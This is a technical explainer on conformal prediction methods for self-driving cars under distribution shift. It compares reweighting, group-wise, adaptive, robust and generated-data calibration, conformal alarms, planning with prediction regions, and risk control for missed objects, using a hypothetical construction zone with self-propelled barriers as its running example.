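Several conformal methods can be used when an operator has no labelled recordings from the new conditions for recalibration. They rely on other information, such as how common each kind of scene has become, which recent forecasts failed, or how far conditions could shift. Their guarantees depend on that information being right. A construction zone of a kind nobody has recorded would be a hard test for all of them. For example, self-propelled barriers could move slowly along the road and mark the lane instead of cones.

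### Weighting the calibration examples

Suppose engineers recorded 90 crossings by day and 10 at night, but the car will do half its driving at night. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows that the engineers can still use these recordings if they give the night ones more weight. The method is for covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes.

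Let w(x) be the probability of input x in use divided by its probability in the calibration data. For a new input x, the score of calibration example i gets the weight

w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to a score of infinity that stands for the new example. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weights reach 1 − α. If w is the same for every input, all the weights are 1/(n + 1) and this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Coverage is at least 1 − α, averaged over the scenes the car meets in the new conditions.

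In the example, w is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night scenes and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day scenes. Suppose every night error is larger than every day error, and the target is 90%. Without weights, the threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 errors, which is the smallest night error. It covers only about 9% of night scenes, and overall coverage is about 55%. With weights, the threshold is the ninth smallest of the ten night errors, and overall coverage is about 91%. Night coverage is still only 82%, because the guarantee applies only to the average over day and night.

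Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, resampling the test points so that some conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the resampled points, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more from split to split for the weighted intervals, because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 36 for the 100 crossings.

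Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar method for label shift, with weights based on the change in class frequencies.

The guarantee requires that every input that can occur in use also be possible in the calibration data. The moving barriers aren't, so computing w(x) for them would require dividing by zero. As w(x) grows, all the weight moves to the infinite score, and the region becomes the whole plane. In the day-and-night example, the region becomes infinite once w(x) exceeds about 11. An infinite region is appropriate for the barriers because the recordings contain no information about how vehicles move around them, and the car could treat such a region as an alarm.

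But nobody knows the true w for camera images. Tibshirani and colleagues note that engineers can estimate it if they have many unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. A common way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives x a probability p of being new, the estimate is w(x) = p/(1 − p). The barriers appear in neither set. If the classifier treats them like parked vans, which are common in both, p is 0.5 and w is 1. The car then draws an ordinary region, and the estimated weight doesn't flag the barriers as unusual. The region would be infinite only if p were above about 0.92. An estimator that reliably gave such values to unfamiliar scenes would itself be a good OOD detector.

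Reweighting the old errors also can't correct for a change in behaviour. If drivers in one city obey temporary lane markings and drivers in another ignore them, the same image leads to different paths.

### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of scene

Engineers can also divide scenes into groups, such as ordinary streets, junctions and construction zones, and calibrate each group separately, so that good results on ordinary streets don't mask failures in construction zones. Coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group, if the group's calibration examples are exchangeable with its new ones.

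This takes a lot of data, because each group needs at least 1/α − 1 examples of its own for a finite region (99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001). If construction zones make up 0.5% of driving, engineers would have to sample about 200,000 scenes at random to get 999 with construction zones. With ten equally common kinds of zone, each in its own group, they would need about two million. They can search for zones instead, but they mustn't favour the easy ones.

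In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, Prashar (2024) suggests grouping forecasts by situation, such as turning, merging and motorway driving. Vehicles on a motorway are easier to predict, so their prediction regions could be smaller. But the car has to know the group when it makes the forecast. In the nuScenes test, where coverage fell to 66.9% on turns, a separate threshold for turns would have helped only if the car could tell beforehand which vehicles were about to turn.

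Recognition errors weaken the guarantee in the same way. Suppose a car recognises 80% of construction zones and achieves 99% coverage in those. It uses the radius for ordinary streets in the other 20%, and if that radius always fails there, coverage over all construction zones is about 79%.

The zone with moving barriers has no group of its own. If the car recognises it as a construction zone, it uses the radius from zones with cones, which may be too small. If the car mistakes it for an ordinary street, it uses the street radius. Engineers could add a "none of these" group with no calibration examples, so that its region is always infinite, but the car would still need an OOD detector to assign the zone to that group.

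### Adjusting the target after each forecast

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to describe the new conditions at all. Their method makes the regions larger after a coverage failure and slightly smaller after a success. Let err(t) be 1 if forecast t was a coverage failure and 0 otherwise. The accepted failure rate changes by the rule

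α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where α is the long-run failure rate that the engineers want and γ is a step size. The next region aims for coverage of 1 − α(t + 1).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, one failure lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and one success raises it by 0.0005. Ten failures in a row move the coverage target only from 90% to 94.5%. With 99 calibration errors, the radius changes from the 90th smallest error to the 95th, which helps little if the predicted path takes a van straight through a closed lane. After 23 failures in a row, α(t) is below zero and the region becomes infinite.

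A larger γ makes the regions adjust faster. With γ = 0.05, three failures in a row are enough to make the region infinite. But three failures in a row also happen by chance on ordinary streets, so the regions would keep switching between too large and too small.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise. After T forecasts, the actual failure rate differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ),

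where α(1) is the starting value. The proof is short. Once α(t) is negative, the region is infinite and can't fail, so α(t) never falls below −γ. For a similar reason it never rises above 1 + γ. Each failure and success moves α(t) by a known amount, so the total number of failures can't stray far from αT without pushing α(t) out of this range.

For the values above, the bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 forecasts to guarantee a failure rate within one percentage point of the target. That is about half an hour of driving at ten forecasts a second, and the failures need not be spread evenly over that time. The guarantee also allows regions that are useless in a new scene. If every finite region fails among the moving barriers, the method settles into a cycle of about nine infinite regions followed by one finite region that fails, and coverage is 90%.

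The car also detects failures late, because it can't check a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed, and by then it has made 30 more. If every forecast fails from the moment the car enters the zone, it detects the 23rd failure after 5.2 seconds, having travelled about 70 metres at 50 km/h. The guarantee as stated above assumes that each result arrives before the next forecast.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, where results do arrive that quickly. Ordinary conformal intervals failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90% coverage over two-year windows. They report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined. But coverage averaged over two years can stay near 90% despite a bad week, so it does not show that coverage would hold in a construction zone, where a car may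 spend only 20 seconds.

Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods. According to the follow-up paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), that result requires the size of the shift to be known, the data to follow a hidden Markov model, and the predictor to stay fixed. The follow-up describes all three assumptions as unrealistic in practice and gives a result without them. Its method also adapts to changes in the size of the shift, but still only after errors are observed.

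### Assuming a largest possible shift

Robust conformal methods enlarge the prediction region in advance. Engineers assume that the errors in use follow some distribution within a distance ρ of the distribution of calibration errors. The set of all such distributions is called a divergence ball of radius ρ. The method chooses a threshold that gives enough coverage for the worst distribution in the ball.

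The required correction depends on the measure of distance. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, taken over the new distribution. If a threshold covers a share β of the calibration distribution, its worst coverage in the ball is the smallest z for which

z log(z/β) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

To keep z at 90%, engineers need a β of about 95% for a radius of 0.02, 99% for 0.14 and 99.9% for 0.37. When β is 99.9%, they need at least 999 recordings to get a finite region.

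Engineers have to choose the radius ρ, but they can't tell from the calibration data how different the next city or construction zone will be. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that nobody can know the radius without prior knowledge, and that engineers could tune it by trial and error. The guarantee doesn't apply if the radius is too small, and the car has no room to drive if it is too large.

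With KL divergence, some shifts lie outside every ball. If the new conditions can produce errors in a range where the calibration distribution has zero probability, the divergence is infinite, even if such errors occur only once in 10,000 forecasts. Prashar calls this requirement for overlap a major limitation and suggests a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the errors have to move to turn one distribution into the other. One version limits the movement of every error. If no error grows by more than 2 metres, adding 2 metres to the radius of every region preserves the guarantee. This could work among the moving barriers, but engineers would have to guess the 2-metre limit for a scene they hadn't imagined.

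### Shifts that the car causes

Other drivers react to a self-driving car, so forecast errors measured without the car present may be too small. Prashar's thesis tries to estimate this shift during the drive. The planner compares its recent forecasts with what happened. If a vehicle has strayed too far from its forecast, the planner uses a KL ball to enlarge that vehicle's prediction region.

One vehicle doesn't provide enough data to measure a new distribution of errors, so Prashar uses a formula instead. It multiplies the calibration errors by

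1 / (1 − 0.2e^(−d²/128)),

where d is the distance to the car in metres. Errors grow by 25% at zero distance, 14% at 8 metres and almost nothing at 30 metres. The KL divergence between the enlarged and original errors becomes the radius of the ball. The radius therefore depends on distance and on two constants that Prashar chose, and not on how badly the last forecast failed.

Prashar tested the planner in a traffic simulator on 100 scenes from nuScenes, changing other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and adding new vehicles every four seconds. The coverage target was 80%.

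| Planner | Coverage | Average region size | Time steps in a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the shift | 70% | 0.50 m | 22% |
| Estimates the shift | 77% | 0.52 m | 16% |
| Always assumes a severe shift | 93% | 0.73 m | 24% |

The planner with the highest coverage drove worst. Its large regions often left no path between the vehicles on either side, and it went off the road. Prashar's planner did better but still missed the coverage target, which suggests that the formula underestimated the shift. The last column combines collisions with leaving the road, so it doesn't show whether collisions alone became rarer.

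The size of the regions depends on past errors, but it can also affect future ones. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, address this circular problem for teams of robots. The robots carry out a batch of missions with a safety margin r_old, and the method computes a conformal threshold q from the errors. The new margin r must satisfy

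r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|,

where κ limits how much any error can grow when the margin changes by one unit. (This is the version for one type of robot.) Suppose the old margin is 2 metres and q is 1.2 metres. If κ is 0.5, the margin can shrink to about 1.47 metres. If κ is 9.4, the value used for ground robots in one of the tests, it can shrink only to about 1.92 metres, and the robots need another batch of missions before the next change.

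The method treats each mission as a single example, so errors within a mission may depend on each other. It guarantees coverage for the next mission, separately for each type of robot, with a chosen level of confidence over the calibration data. It needs a starting margin already known to be safe.

In a simulation of six drones carrying a load, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a 90% target. In another simulation, 24 ground and aerial robots moved in formation around obstacles. When κ was set to zero, coverage fell below 90% after the first change of margin, so the correction was necessary there.

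For the drones, Cherenson and Panagou derived κ from the known control rules and limits on the disturbances. Nobody has such rules for pedestrians or drivers at a lane closure. The guarantee also requires that the next mission come from the same distribution as the calibration missions, apart from the effect of the new margin, so it doesn't cover moving barriers.

### Generated errors and guessed labels

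Rahaman and colleagues generate new calibration data for the conditions the car observes. They assume that some measurable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, describes how conditions have changed. A diffusion model learns how the prediction errors depend on that quantity. During the drive, the planner measures the quantity, uses the model to generate errors for the measured value, and computes a conformal threshold from them. It then adds a robust margin because the generated errors won't match the real ones exactly.

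They estimate the size of this margin from real errors recorded under the same conditions. For a new value of the quantity, they pool data from the nearest values they have seen. The guarantee holds only if the estimated margin is at least as large as the true mismatch.

Their test used a simulated two-lane corridor with one self-driving vehicle and two other moving agents. The quantity was the agents' average sideways speed. The team made ten environments with gradually changing destinations, trained the diffusion model on five and held out the other five. Both versions with a robust margin reached the 90% coverage target in all ten environments, with almost no collisions. When the planner couldn't revise its first plan, fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and generated data without a margin led to some. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where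 coverage was poor.

Four of the unseen environments lay between two that the model had trained on, and the fifth lay just outside the range. The test therefore provides little evidence about conditions that differ in some other way. If traffic around the moving barriers had an ordinary density and sideways speed, the model would generate errors for an ordinary road. The method is also slow for a car. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors raised planning time from about 42 milliseconds per step to as much as half a second.

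*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled images from the new conditions. In the simplest version, a classifier labels the images and the method calibrates on those labels as if they were true. This tends to make the threshold too low, because the classifier's choice always has the best score. The prediction sets then contain at most one label, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

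The improved version replaces the guessed label with a random one wherever the classifier is uncertain. Random labels usually fit badly, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The engineers decide what counts as uncertain by testing on labelled images from the old conditions.

The theory assumes that class frequencies stay the same and that the images within each class change by only a limited amount. The simplest version guarantees coverage of 1 − α minus two terms. One is the classifier's loss on the old images, which is at least its error rate, and the other grows with the size of the shift. The improved version never has lower coverage than the simplest one, but it doesn't guarantee 1 − α either.

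Siahkali and colleagues added noise to small photographs and handwritten digits and changed their appearance. The target coverage was 80%, and the table shows coverage under three of these shifts.

| Images | Calibrated on old images | Guessed labels | Partly random labels | True labels for new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, medium noise | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, strong noise | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
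| Handwritten digits, strong noise | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 80.3% |

Partly random labels worked well on the photographs, although under medium noise the sets averaged 3.8 of the ten classes, compared with 2.3 for true labels. On the digits, coverage stayed far below the target. The method might help when a fleet moves to a foggy city and can collect images there first. It can't help with the barriers if the classifier has no class for them, because even a set containing every known label leaves out the right one. A construction zone also changes the class frequencies, which adds another term to the coverage loss.

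### Which methods reach an unforeseen scene

The table compares the methods' requirements and what each would do in the zone with moving barriers.

| Method | What engineers must supply | Guarantee | Response to the moving barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | The ratio w(x), and unchanged outcomes for each input | Average coverage in the new conditions | Infinite region with the true ratio; possibly an ordinary one with an estimate |
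| Group-wise | Enough examples of each group, and a way to recognise it | Coverage within each group | The radius of another group, or an infinite region if recognised as new |
| Adaptive | Quick feedback on each forecast | Average coverage over a long period | Larger regions after several seconds of failures |
| Robust | A limit on the shift | Coverage for every shift within the limit | Enough coverage only if the limit was large enough |
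| Estimated interaction (Prashar) | A formula for how errors grow near the car | Coverage if the formula gives a large enough radius | A correction based on distance, after a forecast has failed |
| Changing margins (Cherenson and Panagou) | κ, a safe starting margin, and similar missions | Coverage on the next mission, with chosen confidence | No guarantee |
| Generated errors (Rahaman and colleagues) | The right quantity to measure, and a limit on the model's mismatch | Coverage within that limit | Errors for an ordinary road, if the quantity looks ordinary |
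| Guessed labels (Siahkali and colleagues) | Unlabelled images, stable class frequencies and a limited shift | A lower bound, usually below the target | No correct label available |

None of these methods can guarantee a region that is small enough to drive around and still covers the vehicles near the barriers, unless the engineers happened to assume a large enough shift. Weighted and group-wise calibration can respond with an infinite region as soon as the car detects the barriers, but only if another component flags them as new. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need this flag, but it responds only after a series of wrong forecasts.

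## Conformal calibration in alarms and in path planning

An OOD detector could flag new scenes, and engineers can use conformal calibration to set its threshold. They can also give conformal regions to the planner, which then keeps the car out of them. Each use comes with a guarantee, but neither guarantee limits how often the car crashes.

### Conformal p-values

Suppose engineers hold back 99 familiar scenes from training and compute the detector's score for each, with higher scores for stranger scenes. For a new scene x with score s(x), the conformal p-value is

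p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scenes scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1),

where n is 99. If three calibration scenes look at least as strange as the new one, p is 4/100, or 0.04. The car raises an alarm when p is 0.05 or less.

A familiar scene that is exchangeable with the calibration scenes is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is among the five strangest 5% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 5%. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note that detectors often lack such a guarantee, and that this calculation provides it for almost any score, however complex the model.

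With n calibration scenes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a lower false alarm rate needs more scenes. The 0.0095% rate from the earlier example of rare unfamiliar frames takes more than 10,500 independent calibration frames.

The guarantee doesn't limit misses, because the calibration uses no unfamiliar scenes. Suppose a detector ignores the camera images and gives every scene a random score. Its p-values are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 for familiar and unfamiliar scenes alike. The false alarm rate is 5%, as promised, but the detector misses 95% of unfamiliar scenes. The density model that scored house numbers as more typical than the kind of images it was trained on would probably do even worse, flagging almost none of the house numbers with the same valid 5% false alarm rate.

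Like coverage, the limit on false alarms holds on average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration scenes, the false-alarm rate for any one set typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid, with a chosen confidence, for the calibration set the engineers have. A detector that uses them sometimes catches fewer outliers.

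Combining p-values from many frames causes another problem, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually ordinary scenes, every new frame looks a little too strange. Bates and colleagues analysed Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5% and a batch three times as large as the calibration set, the true rate approaches 20.5% as the batch and calibration set grow. Engineers can correct for this by raising the test's threshold, but the calculation assumes that the new frames are independent, and frames from one drive aren't.

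### Calibrating on unsafe situations

Engineers can limit missed alarms by calibrating on situations that should have caused one. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this for a driver-warning system in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. A model predicts where nearby road users will go, and the system computes how close they will come to the car. The calibration examples are past unsafe situations, meaning those in which someone came closer than a set limit.

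Suppose the engineers sort 59 such examples by predicted distance, from smallest to largest. If the 57th distance is 12 metres, the system raises an alarm whenever the model predicts 12 metres or less. A new unsafe situation is equally likely to take any of the 60 places in the ranking, and the system misses it only in the last three, so the miss rate is 3/60, or 5%.

Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate requires only about 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 are enough in practice to avoid too many false alarms. With far fewer, the alarm has to sound nearly all the time. Luo and colleagues prove that if a system relies only on how a new case ranks among T unsafe examples and guarantees a miss rate of ε, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples and a 1% miss rate, the false alarm rate is at least 90%.

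In tests on nuScenes with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within its limit and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a robot that picks up objects, where the alarm should warn of a failed grasp. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within its limit, but the alarm went off in 90% to 95% of safe cases. A useless score causes too many misses if engineers calibrate on familiar scenes, and too many false alarms if they calibrate on unsafe ones. The false alarms are much easier to notice because ordinary driving produces them every day.

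*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor in the CARLA driving simulator that uses a vision-language model to judge whether a planned path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision. The monitor was meant to include the label "unsafe" in its output for 90% of unsafe paths. When its threshold was calibrated on safe and unsafe cases together, it did so for only 70.9% with one model and 66.7% with another.

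The limit on misses applies only to unsafe situations that are exchangeable with the collected ones. Suppose the engineers collected their data on ordinary streets, and the car meets a construction zone with moving barriers. If the model predicts that a van will stay in its lane, 20 metres away, the system raises no alarm, even if the van is about to swing into the car's path. Including construction zones in the data may not be enough, because the miss rate is an average. Like marginal coverage, it can look acceptable overall even if the system often fails in rare scenes.

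Luo and colleagues add that the misses may be correlated. They argue that this matters little to a driver who rarely meets danger but makes the guarantee less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. For example, several of Waymo's entries into closed lanes happened on the same day. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the miss rate varied little from one random split of the data to another. But they took only one path from each scene, so they didn't test what happens when many cars meet the same confusing layout.

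### An alarm that changes how the car drives

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes SODA-MPC, a system that connects a conformal alarm to a fallback. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner computes a path several seconds ahead, the car drives the first part of it, and the planner computes a new one.

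Ten small networks each predict a pedestrian's next position from the previous 14. The alarm signal is the variance of the ten predictions along the direction where they differ most. Contreras and colleagues took one moment from each of 100 recorded crossings and used the 97th smallest of the 100 signals as the threshold. The expected false alarm rate is 4/101, or about 4%.

While the signal stays below the threshold, the planner avoids the average of the paths that the networks predict. After an alarm, it ignores the networks and assumes that the pedestrian could run in any direction at up to 4.5 metres per second, so it has to keep the car out of a disc that grows with time. After one second the disc is 9 metres across, wider than the simulated road (7.2 metres).

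In the simulation, a car approaches at 10 metres per second while a pedestrian crosses about 40 metres ahead. Contreras and colleagues ran each controller 20 times. In half of the runs, the pedestrian followed a real recorded crossing. In the others, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car at 4.5 metres per second, as someone staging an accident for insurance money might.

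SODA-MPC had no collisions. It got past the pedestrian in 60% of the ordinary crossings, and otherwise stopped or waited. A controller that always relied on the networks got past in 70%, but hit the pedestrian who ran at the car. One that always planned for the worst case had no collisions, but consistently failed to reach its destination. By switching between the two approaches, SODA-MPC kept most of the progress and avoided the crashes, at least in this scenario. But ten staged accidents are too few to rule out a true collision rate as high as about 26%.

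The alarm was about 0.4 seconds late in all ten runs, and the car travels 4 metres in that time. The system checked the signal about five times a second. It failed to detect the behaviour at the first two checks after the pedestrian started running, but detected it at every later check, for an overall detection rate of 91.3%.

Contreras and colleagues state that the conformal guarantee covers only false alarms. The 91.3% was measured on one kind of strange behaviour, probably an easy one to detect, because the people in the training data walked at about 1.1 metres per second on average. As with any ensemble, the networks could all make the same wrong prediction, for example about a road worker who is about to stop in the lane, and the alarm would not go off.

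Another weakness is that the calibration examples came from the same 100 crossings as the training examples. The 14 positions before one moment are nearly the same as those before the next, so the networks had trained on examples almost identical to the calibration ones. This probably made them agree more than they would on a new crossing, which would set the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms. The effect seems to have been small, since the false alarm rate on ten new crossings was 4.4%.

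A second test used Trajectron++, a larger predictor, on nuScenes, with 100 calibration scenes that the predictor hadn't trained on. The detector flagged a pedestrian if the signal passed the threshold at any moment. It caught 211 of the 230 pedestrians whose paths the researchers had altered to head toward the car. It also flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary pedestrians, or 13.9%, although the expected false alarm rate for a single moment was 4%. An operator who wants few false alarms per pedestrian therefore has to calibrate on whole encounters.

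### What the worst case leaves out

The fallback allows for a pedestrian running in any direction, but it draws no disc for a person the car hasn't detected, and the disc is too small for anyone moving faster than the assumed running speed. Someone on an electric scooter at 25 km/h covers 6.9 metres per second and would be almost 5 metres outside the disc after two seconds.

The planner also needs a path that avoids the disc, and no such path may exist if the alarm comes when the pedestrian is already close. The simulated car could reverse, and there was no other traffic. On a real street, a car that brakes hard or backs away from one person may collide with a cyclist behind it.

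The alarm depends only on how pedestrians move, so it wouldn't respond to a closed lane with nobody in it. Even if something else raised the alarm there, the fallback would keep the car away from people but could still let it drive between the cones. A fallback for construction zones would have to treat people as unpredictable and uncertain parts of the road as closed.

### Planning around a region for each step

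Lindemann and colleagues give the planner a conformal region for every future step, without waiting for an alarm. If ŷ is a pedestrian's predicted position at one step, C is the radius of the region and m is the distance the car must keep, the planned car position x has to satisfy

distance(x, ŷ) ≥ m + C.

The planner keeps the car at least C + m from the pedestrian's predicted position ŷ, where C is the radius of the region and m is the required distance. If the pedestrian's true position y lies inside the region, it is at most C from ŷ, so the car is at least m from the pedestrian. For example, with a radius of 1.2 metres and a required distance of 2 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 3.2 metres from the predicted position.

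To cover the whole drive, they divide the accepted failure rate among the steps, so 5% over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step. That requires at least 399 calibration trajectories, and with exactly 399, each radius is the largest error in the set. They had 2,000 simulated trajectories for a scene with three pedestrians, so each radius was the fifth-largest error.

The pedestrians stayed inside every region predicted at the start in 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), against a target of 95%. Dividing the allowed failure probability among the time steps allows for the case in which failures never happen together. Failures at neighbouring steps tend to happen together, so the regions are larger than they need to be.

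The car replans at every step, so the proof only requires each forecast to hold for the next step. The forecast regions for later steps help the planner avoid positions from which no safe path continues. By the theorem, the car keeps its distance from pedestrians throughout the drive with at least 95% probability, provided that a permitted plan exists at every step and that the car's driving doesn't change how the pedestrians walk.

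Lindemann and colleagues also tested the planner in CARLA, at a junction with four pedestrians. It broke the required distance in one of 100 runs. They say that this confirms the theorem, but the planner departed from the theorem in several ways:

- Each run had 60 steps, but they divided the 5% over only 30 because calibration data were limited. For all 60 steps, this guarantees 90% at most.
- For each look-ahead time, they used the smallest radius from any point in the drive.
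- They let the planner break the distance rule at a cost when it had no other option, because their model of the car didn't quite match the simulator.

The result is good evidence for this planner at this simulated junction. It doesn't test the 95% guarantee, which applies to a planner without these changes.

Contreras and colleagues included the same method in their comparison. It did as well as SODA-MPC on ordinary crossings, but the car hit the pedestrian who ran at it, because the method's radii came from people who were simply crossing. The comparison was somewhat unfair. They calibrated the method on 20 trajectories, which give a finite radius only if each step is allowed to fail at least 4.8% of the time, so they can't have divided a total failure rate of 5% among the steps. Dividing it would have made the regions larger, which might have prevented some of the collisions.

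### From coverage to collisions

Even with a correct guarantee, coverage is only one of the things that keep the car from hitting someone. Roughly,

P(collision) ≤ P(coverage failure) + P(undetected object) + P(no safe plan) + P(car doesn't follow its plan).

Conformal calibration of the forecasts limits only P(coverage failure). The others could each be larger.

An undetected object has no region, so the planner treats the space it occupies as free. *Predictive Semantic Safety* assigns the entire plane as the region for a listed object without a valid forecast, so the planner can't ignore it, but this doesn't help with objects that never reached the list. The paper's guarantee also covers listed objects only at the chosen moments, not in the time between them. With two moments a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between them.

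Large prediction regions can leave the car without a safe plan. If two people stand on opposite sides of a 7.2-metre road and each is surrounded by a circular region with a 4-metre radius, the regions block the road. Stopping is fine on a quiet street, but on a freeway it may cause a crash from behind. In the CARLA simulator, Lindemann and colleagues found that a planner had no permitted path if it had to fix its full 30-second route at the start. The planner with the highest coverage in Prashar's tests had a similar problem.

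Most coverage failures, however, are harmless. If the car expects a pedestrian to reach the middle of the road and the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the true position is outside the predicted region but farther from the car's path. The planner also gets a new forecast half a second later. The inequality still counts this as a failure, so it can greatly overstate the risk.

Suppose a car achieves 99.9% coverage in every five-second interval, and the intervals are independent. An hour has 720 intervals, so the chance of an hour without a coverage failure is 0.999^720, or about 49%. At 30 miles an hour, the car has a failure every 42 miles on average. It would match a driver who has one injury crash per million miles only if no more than one failure in 24,000 led to such a crash. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit that fraction, which depends on where the failures happen, because a failure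 beside a road crew is more dangerous than one on an empty street.

Real failures cluster in difficult scenes. If they came in runs of ten intervals and average coverage stayed the same, the chance of any failure in an hour would fall to about 7%, but each run would mean 50 seconds of wrong forecasts in one place.

Fixing this by raising the coverage target requires a lot of calibration data. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of an hour without any coverage failure, however the failures cluster, requires each interval to fail at most 0.0014% of the time. That takes about 72,000 calibration trajectories, all exchangeable with those in the coming hour.

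### Limiting missed objects

Conformal risk control extends the method from coverage failures to other losses, including missed objects. An object detector reports only boxes whose confidence is above a threshold τ, so lowering τ finds more objects and produces more false boxes. Let L_i(τ) be the share of labelled objects in calibration image i that the detector misses. The engineers choose the highest τ for which

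(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for a new image in which the detector misses everything. With 99 images and α = 0.1, the missed shares may add up to at most 9. If they add up to 14 at a threshold of 0.5, 10.5 at 0.3 and 8.5 at 0.2, the engineers choose 0.2 from these three. If the new image comes from the same distribution, the detector then misses at most 10% of that image's objects on average.

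*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina et al., 2025) first calibrates the confidence threshold, then a margin around the boxes and a set of labels for each box. Its main losses for the threshold only count boxes. If an image contains a van and a cyclist, and the detector draws one box around the van and one around a tree, the loss is zero because the count is right, even though the detector missed the cyclist.

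The margin partly makes up for this. The method matches each true object to a nearby box, even if that box belongs to something else, and enlarges all the boxes until they cover enough of the true objects. A van's box could grow to include the cyclist beside it. The planner would then have an area to avoid, but it couldn't predict the cyclist's path because the cyclist wasn't detected as a separate object.

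Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With the detector DETR, limiting the average shortfall in boxes to 2% required keeping about 19 boxes per image, and the measured shortfall was 1.8%. They assume that calibration and test images are independent and come from the same distribution. Randomly splitting one collection nearly ensures this, but the assumption can fail when a car drives into fog.

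Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested conformal risk control on driving images in bad weather. They required a correctly placed box for each object and allowed the detector to miss 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate just below 20% in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

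Night images from the driving dataset BDD100K were much harder, and a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of the objects in them. Calibrating on night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but it produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, so many that a planner avoiding all of them could hardly move the car. The car also has to select the right threshold for the conditions, and the researchers' attempts to recognise the weather from camera images failed to separate fog from other conditions.

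Taylor and colleagues propose letting engineers choose λ, the number of false boxes they would accept to avoid one missed object. If p is the probability that a box is real, keeping the box has an expected loss of 1 − p and dropping it has an expected loss of λp. The car should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), or about 9% for λ = 10. This works only if the probabilities are right. In fog, about 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, so the rule was dropping some boxes it should have kept. The researchers plan to add a conformal limit on misses to this rule.

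All these losses depend on the labels in the calibration images. A missed worker counts the same as a missed parked car, and a missed drum doesn't count if nobody labelled it. Lowering the threshold can't recover objects that the detector doesn't box at any confidence. Such objects made up 11% to 18% of the total in Taylor and colleagues' data, so no threshold could have met a 10% limit on misses. Reducing the misses further would take a better detector or another sensor, such as lidar.

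## What a validated OOD detector would have to show

The California DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it lets them back on the state's freeways. A low FPR95 or a conformal bound on missed detections wouldn't be enough, because a car can correctly flag the scene and still drive into a closed lane. The operator would have to show how often its cars enter closed lanes and how much the detector lowers that rate.

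### A claim about closed freeway lanes

Engineers could start with a claim like this:

- At up to 65 mph, by day or night, the car enters a closed lane in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.
- If the car's own lane is closed, the first alarm comes at least 155 metres before the first cone.
- The car has at most one false alarm in 20 hours of freeway driving.
- After an alarm, the car slows to 45 mph, and it stops if it still can't find an open lane.

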